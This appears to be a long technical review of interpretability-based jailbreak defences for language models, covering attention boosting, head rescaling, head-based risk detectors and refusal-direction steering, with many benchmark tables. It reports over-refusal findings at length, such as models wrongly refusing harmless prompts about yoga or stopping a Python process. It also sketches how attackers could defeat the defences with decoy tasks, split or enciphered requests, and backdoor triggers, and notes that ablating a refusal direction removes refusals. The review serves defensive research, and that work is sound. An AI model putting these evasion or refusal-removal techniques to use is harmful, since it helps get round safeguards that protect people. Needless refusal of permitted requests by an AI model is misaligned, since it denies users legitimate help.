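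The other experiment used backdoored models, which are trained to comply whenever a secret trigger appears. On a poisoned version of Llama-2, the trigger worked every time, even against two of the competing defences, but DETAM reduced its success rate to 8%. A trigger isn't part of the user's request, so DETAM would leave it unmarked and reduce its weight along with that of the other unmarked tokens.

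The threshold experiments are harder to interpret. On Llama-2, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.15, which includes more heads, cut DSN's success rate from 40% to 25%. Both figures are above the 18% that DSN achieved in the main test with no defence. Either the set-up was different, or boosting a few heads made the attack more successful.

### What the boost costs

DETAM more than doubled Llama-2-7B-chat's false refusals on the 250 safe but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, from 32.0% to 66.4%. SafeDecoding and PAT, a defence that adds an optimised prefix to the prompt, were worse, at about 78% each, so DETAM has the best balance of the three, as Li and colleagues claim.

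This result is fairly unsurprising given the mechanism. The request is nearly the whole of an XSTest prompt, so there is no attack text to take attention from. The extra attention on the request, including its alarming word, comes instead from the system prompt and the formatting around the message.

On OR-Bench-Hard, by contrast, false refusals fell from 92.3% to 85.7%. Llama-2 already refused nearly everything there, so it had little room to get worse. The boost may have helped the model give more weight to the words that make these requests harmless, but almost any disturbance might also have turned some refusals into answers. The fall is too small, and the starting rate too high, to offset the XSTest result.

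Li and colleagues also tested how well the model follows explicit instructions. Under strict scoring, the share of prompts on which it obeyed every instruction fell from 29.4% to 26.6%. Instructions about length or format are often outside the core request, so they lose attention.

These side effects were all measured on Llama-2. Li and colleagues say that modifying more heads especially damages the text of less safety-trained models such as Vicuna-13B. Vicuna showed the largest improvement in the main test, but they give no over-refusal figures for it or for the newer Llama models.

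The edit takes almost no time, and nearly all the delay comes from finding the request. Li and colleagues suggest using a small dedicated model to find it, or having the main model state the user's intention at the start of its answer and boosting attention to those words. The second option would need only one pass, but the model would be attending to its own paraphrase, so a jailbreak that corrupted the paraphrase would also corrupt the defence.

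### When the request is hard to find

DETAM treats a jailbreak as a request inserted into a template or attached to one. That describes GCG and DeepInception well, but if DETAM marks the wrong words, boosting attention to them helps the attacker. For example, if a head gives 10% of its attention to the harmful request and 30% to a harmless decoy task, marking the decoy raises the decoy's share to 68% and lowers the request's to 4.5%.

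This could happen fairly easily, because the model that looks for the request also has to read the jailbreak. An attacker could include a prominent harmless task, or tell the model what to report as the user's intention. Li and colleagues don't report how often DETAM marks the right words, so we can't tell whether the failures on WildJailbreak come from this step or from the boost.

Sometimes a prompt has no particular words that are the right ones to mark. A request might be spread over a story so that each sentence looks harmless, or divided into variables that the model has to join together. Boosting attention to only some of the pieces may not restore the meaning that would have triggered a refusal. With an enciphered request, the tokens are easy to find, but boosting attention to them won't help unless the model can decode them. None of the five main attacks was a cipher, so the effect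 on enciphered requests remains untested.

A defender can also look for the attack text and weaken its influence. *Unified defense for large language models against jailbreak and fine-tuning attacks* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to measure how strongly each prompt token affects the chance that the model will open with "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The method then shrinks the input vectors of the most influential 20% of tokens to a fifth of their length, so that the model pays more attention to the rest.

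When Yi and colleagues removed this step, jailbreak success rose by at least 10% and over-refusal fell by about 1%. This suggests that the step helps block jailbreaks while adding few needless refusals, but it is only one part of a system that also includes trained classifiers and retrained feed-forward weights. The step can also shrink the harmful request itself, because the gradient's size shows that a token affects the opening but not whether it pushes towards "Sure" or away from it.

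### Sharpening attention without finding the request

Attention Sharpening avoids the search altogether. Hu and colleagues add a temperature T to the attention calculation for prompt tokens:

a′ᵢ = A · exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the usual score, q·kᵢ/√d, and the sum covers only the prompt. A is the total attention the head was already giving to the prompt, so the split of attention between the prompt and the answer so far doesn't change. The formula has no effect at T = 1 and exaggerates the differences in attention between prompt tokens when T is below 1.

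If two tokens have attention shares of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 squares each share before rescaling, which gives 0.36/0.52 and 0.16/0.52, or about 0.69 and 0.31. A temperature of 0.2 gives about 0.88 and 0.12. This sharpening happens in every head and for every token of the answer.

The formula treats request tokens and attack tokens alike. If a token in the attack suffix has twice the weight of a request token, a temperature of 0.5 raises that to four times the weight. Sharpening can therefore worsen the loss of attention to the request, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the defence can work in two ways. In heads that still give the request more weight, it restores attention to the harmful words and triggers a refusal. Where attention goes to the attack text, the model may attend so little to the request that its answer no longer gives the attacker what they asked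 for.

Only the first of these restores a refusal. Hu and colleagues scored answers with a classifier that looks for harmful content, so a refusal and a useless reply both count as successes for the defence. They don't report whether sharpening raised attention to the request. Much of the benefit may well come from confusing the model about what the attacker wanted.

The main test used prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking that had already succeeded against the undefended models, so the undefended success rate is 100%. Answer quality is the share of 805 AlpacaEval comparisons won against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

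| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate, undefended | Win rate with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Average | 51% | 83.2% | 80.7% |

Sharpening stopped about half of the attacks and lowered answer quality by about 2.4 points. Lower temperatures stopped more attacks but reduced quality further, so Hu and colleagues chose a temperature for each model to balance the two. They didn't test for over-refusal, which is a serious gap given DETAM's results on XSTest. AlpacaEval consists mostly of ordinary requests, so a model could refuse many more harmless requests that contain alarming words without losing many comparisons.

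Token Highlighter, an earlier defence on which Yi and colleagues based their token-shrinking step, did slightly better on both measures, with an average attack success rate of 48% and a win rate of 82.9%. But it has to compute gradients for every prompt, which takes extra time and much more memory. SmoothLLM, which runs the model on 20 scrambled copies of the prompt, reduced attack success to 29%, but the win rate dropped to 66.1%. The main advantage of sharpening is that it needs no second prompt, gradients or extra runs of the model.

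DETAM seems to stop far more attacks than sharpening, but it needs a list of attention heads and the location of the request in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the only model both teams tested. DETAM reduced attack success there from 25% to 1.7%, which leaves about 7% of the original successes, while sharpening left 47%. The attacks and judges differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction makes sense because DETAM always boosts attention to the words it has marked, while sharpening favours whichever words already get the most attention. After a successful jailbreak, those may well be the attacker's.

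## How does rescaling or replacing the output of chosen heads work?

DETAM and Attention Sharpening change which words a head draws on. A defender can instead keep the attention weights unchanged and edit the vector that the head produces, either by mixing in another vector or by multiplying it. The defender then doesn't have to find the request in the prompt, but still has to decide which heads to edit and how strongly.

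### Replacing part of a head's output

Arai, Shibahara and colleagues (2025), in *LLMのアテンションヘッドに着目したジェイルブレイク攻撃の分析と防御手法の提案*, a Japanese conference paper, worked with Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 1,024 heads in 32 layers. They started from pairs of prompts: a harmful request that the model refused, and a GCG version of it that the model answered. They ran the model on the GCG version and, as it generated the first token of its answer, replaced one head's output with the same head's output on the refused request. The head's score is the resulting fall in the probability that the answer starts with "Sure":

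effect = P("Sure" | jailbreak) − P("Sure" | jailbreak, one head's output swapped)

Without a swap, the probability of "Sure" averaged 0.768 over 20 jailbreaks. For about 93% of the heads, the swap changed this average by less than 0.05. But swapping head 1 in layer 4 lowered it by 0.695, head 17 in layer 8 by 0.663, and each of three others by between 0.42 and 0.48.

Those five reductions add up to 2.69, far more than the starting value of 0.768, so the heads can't be making separate contributions. They may work in sequence, with early heads feeding later ones, so that interrupting any one breaks the attack. GCG suffixes are also fragile, so a head could score highly just because changing its output disrupts the suffix's effect.

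A deployed defence can't use this swap directly, because it sees only the jailbreak and not the plain request behind it. Arai and colleagues therefore recorded each chosen head's output on 20 refused requests and took the average, ō. The defence moves the head's output o towards that average:

o′ = (1 − λ)o + λō

At λ = 0, the head's output is unchanged. At λ = 1, the head passes on the same vector for every prompt, so whatever it computed from the current prompt is lost. The edit applies only to the first token of the answer.

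They tested it on 160 GCG prompts and 130 AutoDAN prompts, and counted an attack as successful if the first 32 tokens contained no refusal phrase. The last column of the table gives the share of AlpacaEval requests that the edit caused the model to refuse.

| Heads edited (layer, head) | λ | GCG success | AutoDAN success | Harmless requests newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.0% | 30.8% | – |
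| (4, 1) | 1 | 13.8% | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| (10, 10) | 1 | 15.6% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| (4, 1), (8, 17), (10, 10) | 0.75 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| The same three and (14, 5) | 0.5 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| The same three and (14, 5) | 1 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 28.3% |
| The same three, (14, 5) and (4, 6) | 0.75 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Editing head 1 in layer 4 or head 17 in layer 8 stopped most GCG attacks without making the model refuse harmless requests, but did nothing against AutoDAN. Editing head 10 in layer 10 stopped nearly all the AutoDAN prompts, but it was also the only one of the three edits that caused needless refusals. The heads were selected using only GCG jailbreaks, so the selection probably included some heads that matter for GCG suffixes in particular and others that are closer to the refusal itself. Pushing the output of the second kind towards its average on refused prompts makes a refusal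 more likely whatever the prompt, which would explain why it also works against AutoDAN.

The best settings give impressive results for an edit to three or four of 1,024 heads. Accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most two points. But AlpacaEval is a lenient test of over-refusal, and phrase matching may miss some successful attacks because the model can still apologise and then comply after an edit to a single token. The team's later English paper, *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention* (2025), reports a similar result for the same model, with the average attack success rate falling from 39.3% to 1.1%.

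### Finding the heads behind one attack

For the scaling stage of ASGuard, Park and colleagues started from the narrower question of why a model answers a harmful request when it is put in the past tense. They wrote 20 past-tense versions of each of 100 harmful requests, then compared the requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense with those it refused in both.

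For each group they traced a circuit, a sparse set of connections between heads and feed-forward networks that accounts for the difference between the past-tense run and the present-tense run. A connection from component u to component v gets the score

score(u → v) = (zᵤ − z′ᵤ) · (average gradient at v's input)

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs in the two runs, so the first factor measures how much u's output changes. The second measures how sensitive the result is to v's input, averaged over 100 steps along the straight line from one run to the other. Averaging helps because the gradient at one end of the line can be close to zero even if a larger change would affect the result.

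Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections and looked for heads specific to the circuits of successful attacks. They found 11 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 7 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 9 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in OLMo-2-7B. Setting the outputs of Llama's 11 heads to zero cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 29%. Zeroing the same number of random heads changed it by one or two percentage points.

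Silencing a head throws away everything it does, so the next step is to learn a gentler edit. Each chosen head gets its own list of factors, one for every dimension of its output, and training adjusts these factors until the model answers the harmful prompts with a stock refusal. The factors are then the same for every prompt and every token. The full ASGuard recipe also fine-tunes the model's weights, so these are the results for scaling alone:

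| Model | Past-tense attack success | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% → 13% | 28.9% → 66.2% | 68.2 → 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51% → 37% | 12.9% → 42.6% | 74.2 → 73.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% → 26% | 70.5% → 72.4% | 72.2 → 50.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% → 17% | 43.5% → 48.8% | 60.5 → 59.5 |

Scaling alone is not a good defence on these figures. It lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 22 points, more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless prompts and more than tripled Qwen's. One likely reason for the extra refusals is that the scaling stage trains only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, so it never rewards the model for answering a harmless question. Fine-tuning restored the MMLU scores and reduced attack success to between 8% and 19%, but the finished models refused 67% to 88% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

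The control with random heads also favours the chosen heads less than it first appears. When Park and colleagues trained factors for ten random heads from outside the circuits, Llama's attack success rate fell from 42% to 25%, a drop of 17 points compared with 29 for the chosen heads. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose to only 43.3%, compared with 66.2% for the chosen heads, and MMLU dropped by less than a point. Training the chosen heads clearly has a larger effect on refusals. Showing that it also gives a better trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless prompts would require comparing the two versions after adjusting them to refuse equally many harmless prompts.

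Park and colleagues think the chosen heads detect tense and signal to later layers that the question is about history. A linear classifier reading the output of the clearest head distinguished past from present tense 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fits their account, but the accuracy is too low to suggest that the head is a dedicated tense detector, and several of the other heads did worse.

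The heads that the search selects also depend on the attack. On Llama, the same search found four heads for GCG and two for LogiBreak, which rewrites requests as formal logic. Only one of these six, in the model's first layer, was also on the past-tense list. A defender who scales the heads for one attack therefore has little reason to expect protection from the others. The fully fine-tuned Llama did resist attacks it had not been trained on, with GCG's success rate falling from 15% to 1% and LogiBreak's from 30% to 15%. But this model also refuses two-thirds of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, so some of that resistance probably comes from refusing more often in general.

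### One factor per head or one per dimension

AttentionSwitch multiplies a head's whole output by a single factor, while ASGuard multiplies each dimension by its own factor, which can also change the output's direction. Suppose a head's output is (3, 4). Multiplying both numbers by 0.5 gives (1.5, 2), which is half as long and points the same way. Multiplying only the first by 0.5 gives (1.5, 4), which points about 16 degrees away from the original.

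A fixed matrix maps a head's output into the residual stream, so halving the whole output halves what the head adds without changing its direction. But if the output's dimensions shrink by different amounts, the direction changes, and later layers may never have received such a vector from that head during training.

Multiplying a head's output by a single positive factor can weaken a head that pushes against refusal, but can't reverse its effect. Separate factors for different parts of the output can amplify the useful part and suppress the rest, and negative factors can reverse parts of the output.

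Obidov and colleagues compared the two options within AttentionSwitch, on five models from 7 to 27 billion parameters. The average DSR was almost the same, at 96.6% with one factor per head and 96.2% with one per dimension. With one factor per head, the models wrongly refused 10.1% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 12.7% with one per dimension, and gave helpful answers to 97.7% of ordinary instructions, compared with 95.9%. This may well be because a single factor keeps the direction of the head's output. But each version was trained on only 30 examples, and separate factors can overfit those more easily, which could produce the same pattern.

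### How AttentionSwitch sets its multipliers

A fixed factor has to suit every prompt, although the same head may help a refusal on one prompt and hinder it on another. AttentionSwitch therefore computes its factor from the head's query at each prompt token:

α = exp(λ · tanh(q̃·w/√d + b)), with λ = ln 5

Here q̃ is the query rescaled to a standard length, so only its direction counts, and w and b are learned separately for each head. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, α lies between 1/5 and 5. If the expression in brackets is 0, α is 1 and the head's output is unchanged. At 0.5 the output roughly doubles, and at −0.5 it roughly halves. The defence can therefore strengthen a head's output on the words of a request and weaken it on the jailbreak text around them, provided the head's queries differ between the two.

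AttentionSwitch also learns which heads to rescale. It gives every head a trainable score. At each training step, it adds random noise to the scores and rescales only the heads with the highest results, by default the top 20%. Because of the noise, heads just below the cut-off are sometimes rescaled.

This kind of choice is awkward to train. Nudging a score usually leaves the same K heads at the top, so the gradient is zero and training gets no hint about which way to move. Obidov and colleagues get round this by running the model with the real cut-off but computing the gradients as if each head had a smooth weight:

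m̃ⱼ = K · exp(zⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/τ)

where zⱼ is head j's noisy score and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the leading heads. If rescaling a head helps, its score now rises gradually.

Training first fits multipliers for all the heads for 8 passes through the data, so that every candidate has a reasonable multiplier before selection begins. It then learns scores and multipliers together for 12 passes. Finally, it removes the noise, fixes the selection to the K heads with the highest scores, and refines their multipliers for another 8 passes.

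The examples pair harmful prompts with refusals based on those the model already gives, and harmless prompts with the undefended model's answers. This penalises any change to its answers to harmless prompts, which ASGuard's scaling stage does not do.

The multipliers apply only to the prompt, so they affect the answer mostly through the keys and values stored in later layers. A head in the final layer has no later layer to store its effect, so it can influence only the first token of the answer.

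### What the ablations show

To see which parts of the design matter, Obidov and colleagues replaced the prompt-dependent multipliers with fixed ones, and picked the heads before fitting the multipliers instead of doing both together. Each version scaled 20% of the heads and used 30 training examples. They tested the versions on nine kinds of harmful prompt: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, PAIR and six attacks that optimise a string of tokens.

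| Average over five models | DSR | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| Joint selection, prompt-dependent multipliers | 96.58% | 10.08% |
| Sequential selection, prompt-dependent multipliers | 92.65% | 14.40% |
| Joint selection, fixed multipliers | 82.87% | 11.36% |
| Sequential selection, fixed multipliers | 80.78% | 10.96% |

Most of the benefit comes from letting the multiplier depend on the prompt. On average, this adds 13.7 points with joint selection and 11.9 with sequential selection. Choosing joint over sequential selection adds only 3.9 points with prompt-dependent multipliers and 2.1 with fixed ones. Results differ widely between models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all four versions stopped between 98.0% and 99.6% of attacks. OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, stopped only 43.2% undefended. With joint selection, it stopped 56.3% using fixed multipliers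 and 91.6% using prompt-dependent ones.

Joint selection still gives a worthwhile gain, cutting the attacks that get through from 7.4% to 3.4%. But some of that gain may come from comparing it with a weak sequential version. When Obidov and colleagues picked the heads with ASGuard's circuit search and then fitted AttentionSwitch's multipliers to them, the defence stopped 94.73% of attacks, about halfway between the sequential and joint versions. In their tests, the full AttentionSwitch method stopped more attacks than ASGuard, including attacks adapted to the defended model.

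They also varied the number of heads:

| Share of heads scaled | DSR, 30 training examples | DSR, 120 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.6% | 85.8% |
| 10% | 93.2% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| 30% | 96.4% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 95.4% | 98.7% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 96.7% |

Scaling 20% to 30% of heads works best, although results change little from there to 50%. A version that can scale every head could match the sparse version exactly by setting the unwanted multipliers to 1, so when it does worse, the problem must lie in the training. With few examples, extra heads make overfitting easier. As this explanation predicts, the gap between 20% and 100% narrows from 4.3 points to 2.3 when the training set grows from 30 examples to 120.

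### Are there a few safety heads?

The idea that a few heads are responsible for refusals comes in large part from *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), which scores each head by how much it affects the probability that the model rejects harmful requests. Huang and colleagues broke Llama-3's refusals by removing a small share of its heads. They see this reliance on a few heads as a weakness in how developers train models.

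AttentionSwitch's results don't fit a simple version of that idea. With 30 training examples, scaling 1% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B (about ten) gives only a quarter of the improvement that scaling 20% (about 205) does. If the decline beyond 30% comes from overfitting, the 20% figure isn't an estimate of how many safety heads there are either.

Across training runs with different random seeds, 71% to 79% of the chosen heads were the same, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The rest changed from run to run with almost no effect on the results, so many heads seem to be interchangeable.

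If a refusal depends on a chain of heads, removing a few is enough to stop it, but amplifying those few may not restore it once an attack has weakened others. Arai and colleagues did restore refusals by editing three to five heads, probably because they replaced each head's output with one typical of refusals, which is a stronger edit than amplifying its existing output. However, they tested only two attacks on one heavily safety-trained model.

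Which heads count as safety heads also depends on the test. Park and colleagues ran the scoring method from *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* on Llama-3.1-8B. It found heads spread over early and late layers, many of which appeared in the circuits of both successful and failed attacks, and it mostly missed the heads specific to the past tense. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes the reverse of Arai's swap, placing a head's output from the jailbreak into the run on the plain request and measuring how far the next-token probabilities shift. Arai's swap finds heads that an attack needs, while the reverse finds heads that can weaken a refusal by themselves, so the two lists need not match.

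Changing the training data gave evidence that refusal heads are not tied to particular attacks. When Obidov and colleagues used only plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks, the average DSR was 96.4%, about the same as with the usual mix. Using only human-written jailbreaks raised it to 98.3%. This is probably the most useful result of the set for a defender, because it means the method doesn't need examples of the attacks it will face.

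### Reading heads without editing them

Head outputs can also be used to estimate a prompt's risk. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) trains a linear classifier on each head's output at the last token of the prompt, ranks the heads by classifier accuracy on validation prompts and keeps the best 16. It averages the 16 predicted probabilities to get a risk score q between 0 and 1.

AISA doesn't edit the heads, or any other activation. It acts after the final layer, on the scores from which the model picks its next token:

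- If q is 0.4 or less, the model answers normally.
- Between 0.4 and 0.85, AISA shifts the scores towards a stock refusal, and the shift grows with q.
- At 0.85 or more, it forces the refusal and ends the answer.

This makes AISA a decoding defence with an internal detector. Editing the heads depends on the model having a tendency to refuse that can be restored, whereas AISA supplies the refusal itself, so it can protect a model that someone has deliberately fine-tuned not to refuse. On an uncensored Mistral-7B, the average harmfulness score of the answers to HarmBench requests fell from 3.07 to 1.05, where 1 is a refusal and 5 is full help. When the detector gives a prompt a low score, AISA leaves the answer unchanged, whether the prompt is harmless or a jailbreak that the detector missed.

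The defence therefore depends entirely on the detector. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the detector's average accuracy over 13 test sets was 91.9%, compared with 92.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Five of those sets come from the same collection as AISA's training data. On the other eight, AISA averages 93.1% and GPT-5-mini 94.0%, which is still a strong result for 16 small classifiers that add almost no computation.

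The training collection includes harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks, which many studies of activations lack. These examples should help the classifiers learn to detect harm and not just disguise. Accuracy was 87.3% on the test set that mixes plain and disguised requests, both harmful and harmless. It was lowest, at 72.2%, on AEGIS-2, an independent collection of safety prompts.

Song and colleagues found signs of harm at almost every position they tested inside the models. Classifiers on the average head did worse than those at any other position, but classifiers on the best heads did better. Accuracy rose quickly as they added heads, then levelled off or declined. Most of the selected heads were in the middle layers, except in strongly safety-trained models, where the selection shifted to higher layers. A head can be useful for detecting harm without having much influence on refusals,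 so the 16 selected heads aren't necessarily good ones to scale.

The thresholds control how often the model refuses harmless requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, starting the shift at 0.15 instead of 0.4 lowered the average harmfulness score on the main test set from 1.30 to 1.12 but raised false refusals on XSTest from 14 to 47.

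## What does adding a refusal direction do, and why does it refuse harmless requests?

Steering adds a refusal direction directly to the residual stream, whereas rescaling a head can only strengthen or weaken what that head already contributes. Steering can therefore work even when an attack has silenced the heads that normally promote refusal. The simplest form of steering adds the same direction on harmless prompts, which pushes the model towards refusing those too.

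### Finding the direction

The standard way to find a refusal direction is difference-in-means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

r = mean h (harmful) − mean h (harmless)

They computed this vector at every layer for each formatting token between the user's instruction and the model's answer. They then used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the single vector that best causes refusals when added and prevents them when removed, with little other effect.

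To add the direction, they used h′ = h + r for every token at one layer. To remove it, which researchers call ablation, they used

h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

at every layer, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The term h·r̂ measures how far the activation already extends along the direction, and ablation subtracts exactly that much. Addition therefore moves every activation by the same vector, while ablation moves each one by a different amount.

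In 13 open models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction stopped most refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues induced these refusals deliberately, as evidence that a single direction controls refusal, but they are the main side effect of adding the direction as a defence.

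Researchers still use the method, with variations. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares refused prompts with answered ones, instead of harmful prompts with harmless ones. Both comparisons are imperfect, because harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and wording, and refused prompts include some that the model should have answered.

### One push, two refusals

A toy example with two coordinates shows where the needless refusals come from. Let x be how harmful the model rates a request and y how alarming the wording is, and suppose the model refuses whenever x + y is above 5. Subtracting an ordinary harmless prompt at (0, 0) from a plain harmful one at (6, 3) gives the direction (6, 3). Adding half of that direction, (3, 1.5), to every request raises x + y by 4.5.

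| Prompt | Activation (x, y) | Score before | Score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (6, 3) | 9, refused | 13.5, refused |
| Jailbreak | (3, 0) | 3, answered | 7.5, refused |
| Harmless request with an alarming word | (0, 4) | 4, answered | 8.5, refused |
| Ordinary harmless request | (0, 0) | 0, answered | 4.5, answered |

With the push, the model refuses the jailbreak and still answers the ordinary request, but it also refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. A smaller push doesn't help, because the jailbreak needs more than 2 extra points to cross the threshold and the Python request needs only 1. Any push large enough to stop the jailbreak also blocks the Python request.

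### One direction or several?

Later work has qualified the single-direction account of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two of these challenges. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Another group separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, much as *HARC* does.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as declining hate speech, declining to act as if the model had a body, and asking for missing information. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, though several pairs were close to perpendicular.

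Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect. Joad and colleagues built a test of 200 prompts on which each undefended model was right half the time on both harmful and harmless prompts. Across three models and 11 directions, accuracy after steering stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. Most of these results come from steering strengths at which the models refused nearly everything, which forces accuracy close to 50%. But accuracy also stayed near 50% when steering caused fewer refusals. The direction for incomplete requests made Llama-3-8B refuse 65% of the harmful prompts and 70% of the harmless ones.

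Adding different directions mainly changed the style of the refusal. Some produced moral objections, others a short statement of confusion or a reminder that the model isn't human. For most of the 11 directions, ablating that direction alone left the majority of refusals in place, while ablating one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 70% to 87% of them. Refusal therefore seems to have a large shared component and several smaller ones, and adding any of the 11 directions is enough to activate the shared component.

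### Jailbreak Antidote

Shen and colleagues turned steering into a practical defence, Jailbreak Antidote. They find the direction of greatest variation by principal component analysis. At each chosen layer, they pool the last-token activations of harmful and benign prompts and compute the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

where h̄ is the average activation. The safety direction d is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. Unlike difference-in-means, this calculation ignores which prompts are harmful, so it finds a safety direction only if harmfulness is the largest source of variation in the set. If the prompts varied more in length or language, d would probably point along that difference instead.

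Most entries of d are small. Shen and colleagues keep the 5% with the largest absolute values, about 205 of 4,096 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and set the rest to zero with a mask m. They then shift the last token's activation:

h′ = h + α(d ⊙ m)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A larger α makes the model more cautious, and a negative α weakens its refusals. One example in the paper compares a past-tense request about racist letters to couples with a benign request for a letter celebrating a colleague's biracial marriage. At α = 0.14 the model still engaged with the first request. At 0.28 it refused the first request but wrote the benign letter, and at 0.51 it refused both.

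The main test used 100 harmful requests, ten attacks and nine models. The six rival defences all work on the prompt's text, by filtering, paraphrasing or scrambling it, or by adding reminders or examples. The win rates come from AlpacaEval comparisons with the undefended model. The last column gives the rival with the highest DSR.

| Model | DSR, undefended | DSR, Antidote | Win rate, Antidote | Best rival: DSR / win rate |
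|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.2% | 71.8% | 52.0% | 74.5% / 31.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 53.2% | 79.6% | 52.2% | 75.5% / 36.4% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 29.2% | 71.8% | 52.0% | 74.5% / 31.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3% | 95.5% | 51.6% | 81.9% / 32.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9% | 99.4% | 53.0% | 88.1% / 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 78.0% | 51.9% | 86.6% / 26.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5% | 78.1% | 47.4% | 79.4% / 33.9% |
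| Llama-3-70B | 61.4% | 100% | 53.5% | 88.2% / 35.1% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7% | 93.9% | 52.8% | 72.3% / 30.4% |

Antidote stopped the most attacks on five of the nine models. On the other four, a defence that paraphrases the prompt several ways and combines the results stopped more, but its answers to ordinary requests were much worse. The results table has identical rows for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, which is probably a copying error.

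Shen and colleagues think larger models benefit more because they encode safety more fully. The table only weakly supports this, because Llama-3-8B did almost as well as the 70-billion-parameter version and far better than Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size.

The utility results are encouraging but incomplete. On Llama-3-8B, MMLU accuracy rose from 66.7% to 67.4%, and the defence adds almost no running time. Shen and colleagues measured over-refusal only on AlpacaEval, where refusals rose with α. They did not test XSTest or OR-Bench-Hard, where adding a fixed refusal vector should cause the most over-refusal. They also tried 20 values of α per model. If they picked the best one using the same test prompts, the table overstates how well the method works.

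The 5% mask probably works in large part by weakening the edit, as lowering α would. At a given α, editing all the entries lowered the win rate sharply, which Shen and colleagues take as a reason to edit few. But dropping entries also shortens the added vector. If all the entries were the same size, keeping 5% would leave it only 22% as long. Comparing the versions across many values of α accounts for this, and in the paper's plot of safety against utility for Llama-3.1-8B, which does so, the 5% and 100% versions perform almost identically. The choice of entries still matters, since the largest 5% nearly always beat a random 5%.

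### Removing what causes false refusals

If the refusal direction mixes harm with alarming wording, a defender could try to separate the two. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) computes a second vector, f, by taking the average activation on OR-Bench-Hard prompts that the model wrongly refuses and subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts.

Ablating f from Llama-2-7B-chat did stop the false refusals, but the model also began to comply with 46.1% of harmful requests, up from 2.3%. The two kinds of refusal share much of their direction. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the shared part first:

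f′ = f − λ(f·r̂)r̂

If r̂ is (1, 0) and f is (3, 4), setting λ to 1 gives f′ = (0, 4), which is perpendicular to the refusal direction. Setting λ to 0.5 gives (1.5, 4), which still overlaps with it. The method then ablates f′ from the model's activations. With λ = 1, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 65.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, up from 14.8%, and complied with only 3.1% of harmful requests.

| Model | OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered | JailbreakBench requests answered |
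|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 5% → 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 4% → 6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8% → 65.6% | 3% → 5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 5% → 5% |

MMLU fell by less than a point on every model. The improvement on other over-refusal tests was less consistent. On a hard subset of XSTest, the share of prompts that Llama-2-7B answered rose from 13.6% to either 42.4% or 57.6% (the paper's tables give different figures). Lowering λ makes the model more permissive. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama-2-7B refused at λ = 1, answered with warnings at 0.8 and gave plain instructions at 0.6.

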